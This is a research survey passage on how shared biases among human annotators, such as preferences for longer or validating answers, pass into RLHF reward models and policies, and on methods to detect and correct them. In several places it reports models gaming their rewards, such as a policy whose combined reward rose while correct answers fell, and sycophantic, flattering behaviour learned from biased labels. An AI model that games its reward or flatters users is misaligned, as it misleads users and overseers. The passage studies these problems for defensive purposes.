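Two annotators who choose independently and at random agree half the time, and a shared bias towards longer or shorter answers raises their agreement. If each chooses the longer answer 53% of the time, the effect is tiny, with agreement at 50.2%. If each chooses it 73% of the time, as annotators did in MultiPref, agreement would reach 61%.

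Correcting for chance usually doesn't help. Common corrections estimate chance agreement from how often annotators use each label. When an interface shows the two responses in random order, "left" and "right" each win about half the time, whatever the annotators prefer. In the length example, Cohen's kappa, a widely used measure that corrects for chance, would be 0.21, and all of it would come from the bias.

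When one response is better, a shared bias can raise or lower agreement between annotators. If 70% of unbiased annotators would choose the plain response, two of them agree 58% of the time. A bias that produces an even split lowers this to 50%, but a stronger bias that makes 80% choose the validating response raises it to 68%.

The choice of agreement statistic matters more when annotators' biases differ. The three annotators in *Two Emojis of Difference* gave average ratings of 2.86, 4.35 and 3.31. Correlations between pairs of annotators, which don't depend on how generous each person is, were about 0.17. Krippendorff's alpha, which falls when annotators differ in generosity, was only 0.014. Alpha would have been higher if all three had been equally generous, even if that shared generosity was a mistake.

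Averaging more ratings per item also raises reliability without reducing a shared bias. In *k-Rater Reliability*, Wong and Paritosh (2022) twice repeated a study in which people rated how similar 353 pairs of words were. Reliability across the two repetitions was 0.574 for single ratings and 0.940 for averages over 13 people. But both groups of raters came from Amazon Mechanical Turk and followed the same instructions, so any bias common to those workers would have appeared in both sets of averages.

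Experts can agree partly because of a superficial feature too. For *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had 51 lawyers compare legal documents that Claude Opus 4.6 had written to three levels of quality. The lawyers chose the higher-quality document 66.9% of the time, and a lawyer's choice matched the majority of the others 66.2% of the time. The better documents were usually longer, so the researchers regenerated the worse ones to be longer than the better ones and collected 300 more comparisons. They estimated that length was associated with about 66% of the lawyers' original above-chance preference for the better documents.

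That estimate assumes that being longer helps a document as much as being shorter hurts it. Thorough legal work may also need more words. Still, the lawyers' agreement with each other could not have shown how much length mattered.

### Test questions with known answers

Checking annotators against known answers provides an outside standard, which measuring their agreement does not. *Play Favorites* (2025), which measures how much language models favour their own writing, used both checks on its human annotators. The researchers planted deliberately worsened responses as attention checks and removed annotators who repeatedly failed them. A separate, more expert team rated a random set of 210 responses as a gold standard. The researchers also measured agreement and found that all three annotators gave the same rating 81% of the time.

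Attention checks catch carelessness, but a biased annotator can easily pass them. In the running example, an affected annotator leans towards validating responses by 0.62 in log-odds. Suppose the right answer to a test question leads the wrong one by 3 on the same scale. If neither response is validating, this annotator chooses correctly 95% of the time, the same as an unbiased one. If the right answer is the validating one, the biased annotator does better, at 97%. The score falls only when the wrong answer is the validating one, to 92%.

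Test questions work best when the worse response has the suspected feature and the gap in quality is small. For example, if the right answer leads by 0.62 and the wrong answer is validating, an unbiased annotator chooses correctly 65% of the time and the biased one 50%. Such questions are hard to write, because people also have more reason to dispute which response is better when the gap is small. Factual questions are the easiest case, since even a subtle error makes a confident answer wrong.

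The gold standard may also contain the bias. If the expert team shares the annotators' preference for validation, that preference will raise the annotators' scores. OpenAI hired InstructGPT labellers who agreed with its researchers, which would likewise have favoured people who shared the researchers' biases.

### Held-out accuracy

Developers usually test a reward model by holding out some labels from training and counting how often the model scores the annotators' chosen response higher. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk point out that this test cannot reveal a bias if the held-out labels come from the same affected pool.

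A reward model that has learned the annotators' bias scores higher on their held-out labels than one that hasn't. In the running example, a model that scores validating responses 0.12 higher predicts 53% of the held-out choices correctly, while a model without the bias has to guess and gets 50%. If annotators choose the longer of two equally good answers 73% of the time, a model that has learned only to prefer longer answers gets 73%. These models would drop to 50% only if they were tested on labels from people without the bias. A developer who selects the reward model with the highest held-out accuracy may therefore be selecting the one that has best learned the annotators' bias.

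Accuracy can also hide large differences between models. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, trained 25 reward models of each size on the same human labels, varying only the random seeds for pretraining and reward training. On a dataset of chatbot conversations, their 3-billion-parameter models averaged 69.2% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.6 points. Yet when two models from different pretraining runs each picked the best of 16 responses, they picked different ones more than half the time.

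### Agreement between reward models

Such differences suggest training several reward models, averaging their scores, and treating disagreement between them as a warning. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that with $J$ reward models, the policy's shortfall from the best achievable result shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{J}$. But the proof requires the models to be unbiased, and models trained on the same biased labels will be biased too.

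Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, show what an ensemble can and cannot detect. Suppose each model's error on a response is $c+u_j$, where $c$ is common to all the models and $u_j$ is specific to model $j$, and the components are independent. Then

$$\text{variance of the average error} = \mathrm{Var}(c)+\frac{\mathrm{Var}(u)}{J},\qquad \text{expected disagreement} = \frac{J-1}{J}\,\mathrm{Var}(u)$$

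Adding models reduces the second part of the error but not the first. Disagreement between the models doesn't depend on $c$. If five models all give validating responses 0.12 too much reward, their average does too, and they disagree as much as they would without the bias.

Afrin and Shihab also prove that no analysis of the scores alone can solve this, just as labels alone cannot separate quality from a shared bias. Scores that overrate validation by 0.12 are identical to the accurate scores we would see if validation really were worth 0.12. Developers who use disagreement between models to choose responses for human review will miss those that every model misjudges in the same way.

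Ensembles help with errors that their models don't share. In one of Eisenstein and colleagues' tests, a single reward model picked summaries that beat the reference policy's 85.3% of the time, according to a larger reward model. An ensemble of five models from different pretraining runs raised this to 90%. But reinforcement learning against such ensembles still doubled the length of summaries and put about half of chatbot answers into list form.

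Those two habits probably had different origins. Annotators' preferred summaries were slightly longer than the rejected ones, so training may have strengthened a preference for length that was already in the labels. But about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected chatbot answers were lists, so the reward models seem to have shared a mistake that the annotators didn't make. The experiment shows that the models in an ensemble can agree on an error. The claim that they will agree on a bias in their shared labels follows more directly from the theory.

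Combining evaluators that have no preference labels in common can fail in a similar way. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) trained a policy to solve school mathematics problems using rewards from several model evaluators. Late in training, the combined reward kept rising while the share of correct solutions fell. The researchers could see this because they had the correct answers, but prompts about grief or loneliness have no answer key to compare with the reward.

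### Win rates

Developers often judge a trained policy by its win rate, the share of comparisons in which annotators prefer its response to the reference policy's. Suppose training changes the share of validating responses from $\varphi_0$ to $\varphi_1$ and improves nothing else. If annotators choose a validating response over a plain one with probability $\tfrac12+\delta$, then

$$\text{win rate} \;=\; \tfrac12+\delta\,(\varphi_1-\varphi_0)$$

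The new policy has an advantage of $\delta$ when only its response is validating, and a disadvantage of $\delta$ when only the reference policy's is. The probabilities of these two cases differ by $\varphi_1(1-\varphi_0)-\varphi_0(1-\varphi_1)$, which simplifies to $\varphi_1-\varphi_0$.

In the running example, raising the share of validating responses from 50% to 77% gives a win rate of 50.8%. By Lee's rule, detecting this would take about 40,000 comparisons, and it would then look like a slight improvement. Stronger biases produce larger apparent improvements. If annotators prefer the longer answer 73% of the time, a policy that moves from half long answers to all long answers wins 61.5% of comparisons with the old policy, even if none of its answers are better.

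The closest experimental evidence comes from model judges. Eisenstein and colleagues evaluated their policies with a large reward model trained on the same preference data, and again with PaLM 2, which had not seen that data. As reinforcement learning moved the policy further from the reference, the win rate fell more often when PaLM 2 was the judge. The researchers concluded that judges trained on the same preferences can overestimate performance. Nobody seems to have run the same comparison with the original annotators and an independent group of people. Testing on users can also miss a bias, since ChatGPT users responded well to the sycophantic GPT-4o update.

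When there are only a few judges, their individual tastes also may not cancel out. In the simulations by Steen and Markert described earlier, tests that ignored who gave each rating found false differences in about 40% of trials with three annotators, instead of the intended 5%. Even with 60 annotators, the error rate was about 3 percentage points too high.

### Checks that can find a shared bias

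To find a shared bias, a developer needs to compare two things that the bias affects differently. If the developer already suspects a feature, the simplest approach is to show annotators pairs that differ only in that feature. Detecting a 3-point lean takes about 2,900 decisive choices. If annotators can declare ties, a developer might need about 3,700 judgements, based on the median share of ties among the closer Chatbot Arena comparisons, which was 21%. When a feature normally accompanies quality, as length does in legal writing, reversing that association, as Yang and colleagues did, is more informative than removing the feature.

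The developer still has to decide whether the feature should matter, and matched pairs can't reveal a bias that nobody thought to test.

An independently recruited panel can uncover biases that the developer did not anticipate. The new annotators judge the same pairs as the original pool, and the developer looks for kinds of response on which the two groups differ. Telling a 53% share from a 50% share takes about 5,800 independent labels from each group, because both shares have sampling error. It is better to recruit people individually, because hiring them through a handful of vendors would bring back the cluster limit. The panel should also use a different interface and instructions, or the two groups may share any bias those cause. A difference shows only that at least one group is biased, and both groups may still overlook errors in confident prose.

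Afrin and Shihab show that when a panel's ratings are the standard for reward models, the panel's random errors look exactly like a mistake that all the models share. This happens because subtracting the panel's rating from every model's score puts the same error into every difference. Two outside standards with unrelated errors solve this problem. An error in one standard doesn't affect the differences from the other, so the covariance between the two sets of differences reflects only the models' errors. Afrin and Shihab recommend standards of different kinds, such as an exact checker and a separate judge, since two similar language models may well make the same mistakes.

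A developer would have to assign working conditions at random to learn whether they cause a bias. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest comparing annotators under neutral and deliberately stressful conditions, and note that this would need ethical review. Randomly giving some annotators relief, such as longer breaks or fewer distressing prompts, would be easier to justify.

This experiment could be small because it would measure the full 15-point effect on affected annotators, rather than the 3 points that remain after averaging in unaffected ones. Distinguishing 65% from 50% takes only about 220 independent labels per condition. The developer should randomise individuals within each vendor, so that differences between vendors balance out. If the developer instead assigned whole vendors to a condition and $\rho$ were 0.1, Hemming and colleagues' rule would require more than 22 vendors per condition.

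Developers can use repeated items, where an annotator sees the same pair twice, to find careless annotators. A strong, steady bias easily passes this test because it produces the same answer both times. There may also be no distinct group of careless annotators to remove. Ghafouri and colleagues found that inconsistency in PluriHarms varied continuously, with no gap between "good" and "bad" annotators.

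Showing annotators the same pair twice is more useful when the conditions change in between, for example from the start of a shift to the end. If annotators who change their answers mostly switch to the validating response, something about the shift is probably affecting their choices. The developer would need to leave enough time for annotators to forget their first answer, and repeat some pairs under unchanged conditions for comparison.

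Existing records can also help if they include dates and annotator identities. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose estimating each annotator's recent exposure from the share of sensitive prompts in their latest work, and estimating session length from timestamps. The developer could then look for drift within sessions, and for annotators whose labels shift at the same time after a vendor changes its policies. Without identities, the developer could still look for sudden changes and for drift on particular topics. These checks would not detect a bias that was constant from the start.

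### Auditing a finished model

Outsiders rarely have access to labels or annotators, so Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk also propose an audit that uses only a model's responses. It has 200 prompts, 50 in each of four categories: trauma and grief, loneliness, neutral requests for information, and borderline cases where a model might offer either support or a refusal. Auditors collect at least five responses to each prompt from every model. They do this once with a fixed system prompt (standing instructions given to the model before the conversation) and once without, because these instructions can change a model's tone.

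Software then measures how the model offers support. It counts phrases of unconditional validation, records how early the first one appears, and compares the emotional words in the response with the user's. It also classifies each sentence and calculates

$$\frac{V+1}{R+1}$$

where $V$ is the number of sentences that affirm the user's feelings and $R$ the number that redirect the user towards coping strategies, resources or solutions. The strain hypothesis predicts high values only on distressing prompts. For the first two categories, auditors compare the model's replies with people's replies in peer support forums. Those forums often have strong norms of validation, so the comparison may understate how unusual a model is.

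The planned pilot on Tulu 3 would first check whether the measures are reliable. Automatic classifications would have to agree with reference annotations at a kappa above 0.6, and scores for new responses to the same prompts would have to correlate with the original scores above 0.7. The pilot would then test whether the measures rise and fall together on distressing prompts, as the hypothesis predicts. Finally, the gap between distressing and neutral prompts would have to differ across versions of the model by a standardised effect of more than 0.3. Several measures depend on the same sentence classifier, so a fault in it could by itself make them rise and fall together.

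Even with a reliable audit, an auditor cannot identify the cause of a result, because a policy's responses depend on both the reference policy and the reward, and the auditor sees only their combined effect. A 77:23 split could come from the running example's biased labels, with $\lambda=0.1$ and a 50:50 reference policy. It could also come from fine-tuning data that produced a 77:23 split before training on unbiased labels. Or the company may have deliberately added 0.12 to the reward for validation.

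Comparing the finished model with its reference policy would show how much of the split came from fine-tuning, but not whether the reward was deliberate or biased, because both kinds change the policy in the same way. To tell them apart, an auditor would need the instructions given to annotators, and labels linked to their working conditions.

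## What can remove a shared bias, and what must be known first?

A developer who finds that annotators chose the validating response 53% of the time still has to decide how much of that preference to remove, and cannot determine this from the labels alone. Any method that removes a shared bias needs information or a decision from outside the labels, and its results are only as good as that input.

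### Where is zero?

Ferrara and colleagues proved that preference labels reveal how annotators' biases differ, but not how large their shared bias is. Let $a$ be how much a feature actually improves a response, and $b$ the annotators' shared bias towards that feature. On pairs that differ only in that feature, the annotators' average log-odds of preferring the response with it reveal only the sum $a+b$.

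In the running example, $a+b=0.12$. The table shows three ways to divide this sum between $a$ and $b$, and the policy each implies at $\lambda=0.1$ if the reference policy is evenly split.

| Real value of validation, $a$ | Common lean, $b$ | Predicted share of labels | Best policy, validating : plain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.12 | 53% | 50:50 |
| 0.12 | 0 | 53% | 77:23 |
| 0.20 | -0.08 | 53% | 88:12 |

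Knowing which annotators worked under strain would not be enough to remove the bias either. Comparing their labels with their colleagues' would show that they lean 0.62 further towards validation, but someone would still have to judge whether the colleagues are right.

Exam marking has a milder version of this problem. Mignemi and Manolopoulou (2024), in *Bayesian Nonparametric Models for Multiple Raters*, split each rating into the subject's true score, the rater's systematic bias and a residual. Their model can also group similar raters without a preset number of groups. Adding five points to every true score and subtracting five from every rater's bias would leave the ratings unchanged, but it would also leave the students in the same order. A shared bias towards a feature is more harmful because it changes which response ranks higher.

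Absolute judgements can supply some information that comparisons lack. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) studies a model that gives each response both an average reward and a spread. These are not identifiable from comparisons alone, but they become identifiable if annotators also record whether each response exceeds a lower and a higher quality threshold. This wouldn't remove a shared bias by itself, because annotators who overrate responses that validate the user in comparisons could also overrate them when applying the thresholds.

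### Modelling each annotator

Some methods estimate how each annotator differs from the rest. Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, corrects for the different ways people use a rating scale. PRISM's participants score responses from 0 to 100, and some are more generous than others or use a narrower range. PEBS takes a reward model's score $r$ and predicts annotator $k$'s rating as

$$\alpha_k r+\beta_k$$

where $\beta_k$ is the annotator's general generosity and $\alpha_k$ is how strongly their ratings respond to the reward. Estimates from a few ratings are unreliable, so PEBS pulls them towards the population mean. An annotator's own estimate gets the weight

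$$\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+V}$$

where $\tau^2$ is the variance between annotators and $V$ is the sampling variance of the estimate. If the two are equal, the estimate moves halfway to the mean.

On PRISM, PEBS reduced the typical prediction error by 8.58%, from 25.5 to 23.3 points. Adjusting for generosity alone reduced it by 7.46%, but generosity cancels out when one person compares two responses. The reward model's accuracy at predicting which response people preferred stayed at 68.3%, as it must when each annotator's line slopes upwards, because the adjustment then keeps the responses in the same order. On MultiPref, which records preferences instead of scores on a continuous scale, the error fell by only 0.47%.

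PEBS also cannot detect a shared bias, because that bias is part of the population mean. If every annotator gave validating responses five points too many, PEBS would treat those points as correct.

A related method, BBQ, estimates how reliable each annotator is. In *Efficient Bayesian Inference from Noisy Pairwise Comparisons*, Aczel, Theis and Wattenhofer (2025) assume that annotator $k$ follows the Bradley-Terry model with probability $q_k$ and otherwise chooses at random. This works well against careless annotators. When unscreened annotators compared compressed images, BBQ ranked the reference image first, while two rival methods did not.

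BBQ estimates reliability from agreement with its own predictions. If those predictions give an annotator's choice a probability $p$, the chance that the choice was informed is

$$\frac{q_k\,p}{q_k\,p+(1-q_k)/2}$$

Suppose annotators choose the longer of two equally good answers 73% of the time, and BBQ has learned this preference. For an annotator with $q_k=0.8$, BBQ gives a vote for the longer answer an 85% chance of being informed, and a vote for the shorter one 68%. An annotator who ignores length votes for shorter answers more often than the biased majority does, and so gets a slightly lower reliability score.

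Reweighting annotators according to their disagreements has the same weakness. Ferrara and colleagues tried a method that gives more weight to whichever group the policy currently fits worst. It removed only 4–18% of the shift towards the favoured names in their simulated data, and none of the lengthening on MultiPref. *JABER* accounts for the possibility that judges who agree share a bias, and it can select a more informative check instead of another similar vote. However, it still needs access to a check that the bias does not affect.

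### How BA-DPO subtracts a common lean

Ferrara and colleagues supply the missing assumption directly. The developer declares a feature and treats the annotators' shared preference for it as bias. Their method, BA-DPO, then adds one number to DPO, an estimated lean $\hat b$:

1. Training starts with the policy equal to the reference policy and $\hat b=0$.
2. For each label, the method calculates $u$, the difference between DPO's implicit rewards for the chosen and rejected responses.
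3. It adds $\hat b$ to $u$ if only the chosen response has the feature, and subtracts $\hat b$ if only the rejected one does. The loss is

$$-\log\sigma\Big(u+\hat b\,\big(f(y_c)-f(y_r)\big)\Big)$$

4. The policy and $\hat b$ both adjust to reduce this loss.
5. After training, the developer discards $\hat b$ and keeps the policy.

With $\hat b=1$, a choice that favours the feature has an initial training weight of 0.27 and a choice against it has 0.73, compared with 0.50 for either in ordinary DPO. The policy therefore learns less from choices that the lean already explains and more from choices that go against it.

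The loss does not determine whether $\hat b$ or the policy absorbs the shared bias. $\hat b$ absorbs it because this single parameter has a much higher learning rate and adjusts first. The policy then stays near the reference policy's rate for the feature, which serves as the zero point for measuring the bias.

A version with a separate, adjustable lean for each of MultiPref's 227 annotators could represent the same common lean, but it removed only 17% of the lengthening because each annotator's lean received too few updates to catch up with the policy. Assigning the labels to random annotators gave almost the same result (16%), so the annotators' identities were not helping.

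The standard version, with one shared lean per feature, did much better.

| Feature and model | After DPO | After BA-DPO | Share of DPO's shift removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman's name, 0.5B | 96% | 55% | 89% |
| Woman's name, 8B | 97% | 49% | 95% |
| Name associated with Black people, 0.5B | 99% | 61% | 81% |
| Name associated with Black people, 8B | 99% | 56% | 93% |
| Length, 0.5B | 385 tokens | 341 tokens | 45% |
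| Length, 8B | 378 tokens | 344 tokens | 50% |

These gains had only small drawbacks by the available measures. In the experiment on names, BA-DPO moved the policy less far from the reference than DPO did, and a reward model scored the answers about equally with the names removed. In the experiment on length, the 8B model's score fell from 6.5 to 6.1, but the scoring model favours longer answers, so the drop may not mean the answers were worse.

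The larger drawback is that the developer must declare every relevant feature in advance. When Ferrara and colleagues declared only gender in the experiment on names, BA-DPO removed 28% of the shift towards women's names and 1% of the shift towards names associated with Black people. The policy had come to favour Black women's names in particular, so the undeclared racial bias sustained the gender bias.

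R-DPO, which applies a fixed penalty directly to length, removed 77–89% of the lengthening, but the trained policy then slightly favoured the shorter answer when two answers differed in length. At R-DPO's published penalty strength, answers shrank to 138 tokens and used more Markdown than they did after ordinary DPO.

The reference policy is a convenient zero point, but it may already contain the bias. For a feature with an obvious fair rate, such as the gender of a name, a developer can specify that rate instead. Moving a policy from rate $p$ to rate $t$ requires changing the feature's reward by

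$$\lambda\left[\log\frac{t}{1-t}-\log\frac{p}{1-p}\right]$$

In the running example, moving from 77% to 50% at $\lambda=0.1$ requires a change of -0.12, which exactly cancels the bias. Ferrara and colleagues tested this on the small model that DPO had already biased. They used no annotators, only pairs of the model's own answers with the names swapped. The first attempt stopped short of both targets, at 74% women's names and 75% names associated with Black people. After calibration, the averages were 50% and 47%.

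Length has no such target, but labels from annotators known to be free of the bias could fix the zero point, an approach that Ferrara and colleagues suggest but do not test. On pairs that differ only in the feature, 400 independent labels from these annotators would estimate $a$ to within about 0.2. That is precise enough to separate the bias from the rest of a preference as strong as the one for length in MultiPref, but not for the preference of 0.12 in the running example. The developer would also have to explain how they know these annotators are unbiased.

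### Retraining on altered pairs

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* changes the training data instead of the loss. The researchers took labelled pairs in which neither response had an unwanted feature, such as jargon, and had GPT-4o add that feature to the rejected response, keeping the original preference label. They then trained reward models on a mix of these pairs and ordinary examples from Chatbot Arena.

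The reward models' disagreement with the human majority fell from 39.4% to 32.5%. The average gap between the models and people in how often they chose the response with more of the feature fell from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points. Performance on RewardBench barely changed. Disagreement fell by 22.8 points for vagueness, 17.1 for jargon and 3.4 for length, but it rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for structure and from 40.6% to 44.4% for sycophancy.

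The researchers attribute those two increases to overcorrection, since the original reward models had favoured structure and sycophancy no more than people did. This is likely because the added feature appears only in the losing responses of the pairs they built. A reward model can therefore reduce its loss by penalising the feature, even if it had no preference for it before. Adding the feature to the winner in half the pairs would make it useless for predicting the winner, and should push its reward towards zero instead of below it.

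The experiment also uses people's majority votes as its standard, so it shows that retraining can bring a reward model closer to people's preferences, but not that retraining can remove a bias people share. If people's preference for lists is a bias, the greater disagreement about structure could be an improvement.

### The smallest sufficient penalty

Shapira and colleagues correct the reward during policy training, leaving the labels and the reward model unchanged. They seek the policy closest in KL divergence to the ordinary RLHF optimum, among those that agree with users' false beliefs no more often than the reference policy does.

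Their Theorem 6 shows that the developer can obtain this policy by subtracting a penalty $\kappa$ from the reward of every agreeing response, where

$$\kappa=\max\left\{0,\;\lambda\log\frac{m_1}{m_0}\right\}$$

Again, $m_1$ and $m_0$ are the averages of $e^{r/\lambda}$ over the reference policy's responses with and without the feature. The penalty multiplies $m_1$ by $e^{-\kappa/\lambda}$, which makes it equal to $m_0$ and keeps the feature from becoming more common. If $m_1$ is already no larger than $m_0$, no penalty is needed.

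With validation as the feature in the running example, $m_1/m_0=e^{0.12/\lambda}$, so the penalty is 0.12 for any $\lambda$. This penalty returns a 77:23 policy to 50:50 without changing the relative odds of any two validating responses or any two plain ones.

The penalty usually depends on $\lambda$. In the earlier example where one correction in a hundred earns a very high reward, the penalty is 0.79 at $\lambda=2$, 0.09 at $\lambda=1$ and zero at $\lambda=0.5$. A developer who changes the strength of optimisation therefore has to recalculate it. Calculating a separate penalty for every prompt would be impractical, so Shapira and colleagues also derive a single penalty for all prompts that contain a false belief. It prevents agreement from rising on average across those prompts, though agreement may still rise on some of them.

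Either version needs a reliable detector of agreement and a way to recognise when the user is wrong. The detector could be a language model, a small trained classifier or a probe of the policy's internal activations. Suppose it catches 90% of validating responses in the running example and wrongly flags 10% of plain ones, regardless of their reward. At $\lambda=0.1$, a penalty of 0.12 would leave the split at 57:43. The validating responses that the detector misses would grow from 10% to 27% of all validating responses, because optimisation favours those that escape the penalty.

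Shapira and colleagues did not train a model with their penalty. They cite an experiment by Papadatos and Freedman in which subtracting an agreement score reduced sycophancy under best-of-$N$ selection. That result supports the general approach, but not the claim that their minimal penalty preserves more of RLHF's benefits than a cruder one.

### Giving suspect labels less weight

Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, reduce the influence of choices that look biased. They put a weight $w$ into the Bradley-Terry formula:

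$$P(y\succ y')=\sigma\big(w\,[r(y)-r(y')]\big),\qquad w=\sigma\big(k(\theta-D)\big)$$

$D$ is a language model's estimate of the probability that a cognitive bias influenced the annotator's choice. The settings $\theta$ and $k$ determine where the weight starts to fall and how sharply. A label with a weight near zero has almost no effect on the reward model. An earlier workshop paper, *Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback*, also adjusted the formula to account for how reliable an annotator's judgement was likely to be, and obtained preference models that rewarded factual accuracy more.

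Horter and colleagues used questions designed to trigger known biases, such as the Linda problem, in which people judge that a woman is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller of any kind. Each training pair contained a correct answer and a biased one, and simulated annotators chose the biased answer three times out of four.

Before training, the model answered correctly 42.4% of the time on the main test set of 2,900 questions. Ordinary training on these labels lowered that to 1.8%, while training with the weights raised it to 67.6%. When biased labels outnumbered correct ones by five to one, the weighted version still reached 53.5%. Its score on TruthfulQA, a separate test of factual accuracy, did not change significantly.

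With three biased labels for every correct one, the correct answer gets the higher reward only if each correct label has more than three times the weight of each biased one. The judge must therefore detect the bias reliably. The correct-answer rate rose by over 80 points for the 21 types of bias that the judge detected with more than 85% accuracy, but by at most 1 point for the four where its accuracy was close to chance.

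The judge is the main source of outside information here, but the researchers also used 20 annotated examples of each bias in the main dataset to reverse the judge's estimates where they consistently pointed the wrong way. They chose $k$ and $\theta$ using questions with known answers, which a developer deciding how comforting a chatbot should be does not have.

Without one, it is easy to overcorrect. In the running example, giving the labels for validating responses about 89% of the weight of the others would make the rewards equal. If a judge halved their weight, the fitted reward difference would go from 0.12 in favour of validation to about 0.70 against it.

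### Changing how people give labels

Preventing a bias can be easier than correcting it, since the developer may not have to measure the affected feature. Hiring from more vendors is the obvious step when vendors have different habits. If adding a vendor costs as much as hiring $C$ annotators, the most precise design for a given budget has

$$n=\sqrt{\frac{C(1-\rho)}{\rho}}$$

annotators per vendor. With $C=100$, that is about 100 annotators when $\rho=0.01$ and 30 when $\rho=0.1$.

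Adding vendors does not reduce the average bias if each vendor is equally likely to have it. In the earlier vendor example, going from five vendors to fifty lowers the standard deviation of the shift from 2.7 points to 0.8, but the expected shift stays at 3 points. Using more vendors protects the developer from an unusually large shift, but it also makes some shift almost certain.

Having one group write the prompts and another label the responses would address the self-agreement that Shapira and colleagues suspect. This helps most when few annotators share the prompt writer's mistake. Suppose people who share a misconception choose the agreeing answer 80% of the time, and others choose it 40% of the time. Writers with the misconception who label their own prompts would choose it 80% of the time. Independent annotators would choose it 44% of the time if a tenth of them share the misconception,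 but 64% if three fifths do. The drawback is that the labels no longer come from the person who knows best what the question meant.

If strain causes the bias, better working conditions would reduce it. In the running example, halving the share of affected labels would also halve the shift, to 1.5 points, and the extra reward, to 0.06. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk have not shown that strain shifts preference labels, so the size of the benefit is unknown. But annotators have good reasons to want longer breaks and less distressing work anyway, and these changes are unlikely to make the labels worse.

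Developers can also try to change how annotators choose. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2026) ran human studies on whether people can be influenced to express preferences closer to the preference model a learning algorithm assumes. To counter a bias towards length, developers would similarly train annotators to judge content and ignore padding. The instructions then define what counts as an unbiased judgement, and any mistake in them becomes a new shared bias.

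Reweighting helps when the pool has the wrong mix of people. Suppose 80% of annotators belong to a group that chooses the validating response 60% of the time, and the other group chooses it 45% of the time. The overall share is 57%. If the developer wants to represent a population divided equally between the groups, reweighting lowers the share to 52.5%. It also makes 1,000 independent labels only as precise as 640, because each of the smaller group's labels counts for more.

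Reweighting requires groups that differ in the relevant preference, and the usual demographic groups may not. When Raj compared PRISM participants by six characteristics, including age, education and politics, only gender had a statistically reliable link to how they used the rating scale, and it explained under 2% of the variation in how generous their ratings were. This is only indirect evidence, because using a scale differently is not the same as having a different preference for validation. Reweighting also cannot remove a bias that all the groups share.

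### Removing a preference people really hold

If the preference was sound, each of these corrections makes the model worse. The gains in win rate calculated earlier then become losses of 11.5 points for the strong preference for length and less than 1 point in the running example. Developers therefore need the most careful justification for removing strong preferences, although these also do the most damage if they are biases.

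Shapira and colleagues reduce the risk by penalising agreement only when the user is wrong. A penalty on all agreement would also discourage a model from agreeing with true statements, which annotators often rightly prefer. Similarly, validation may suit someone who is grieving but be out of place in an answer about tax.

Horter and colleagues acknowledge that letting a language model reinterpret people's choices risks paternalism. They reply that they intervene only where long-running psychological experiments have shown that people choose less rationally. This defence is good for the Linda problem, where the popular answer breaks a rule of probability, but much weaker for a preference for comfort, which breaks no rule.

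Corrections can also work less well for some people than for others. PEBS improved predictions for 71.9% of annotators and worsened them for 28.1%. It pulls its estimates for people with few ratings most strongly towards the population mean, and Raj warns that this could disadvantage underrepresented groups if they supply fewer ratings.

Ferrara and colleagues argue that the people affected should help decide what counts as bias. A developer could start with the annotators, showing them the pattern in their choices and asking whether they stand by it. The developer would need to interpret their answers carefully, since people may be reluctant to admit that they like flattery.
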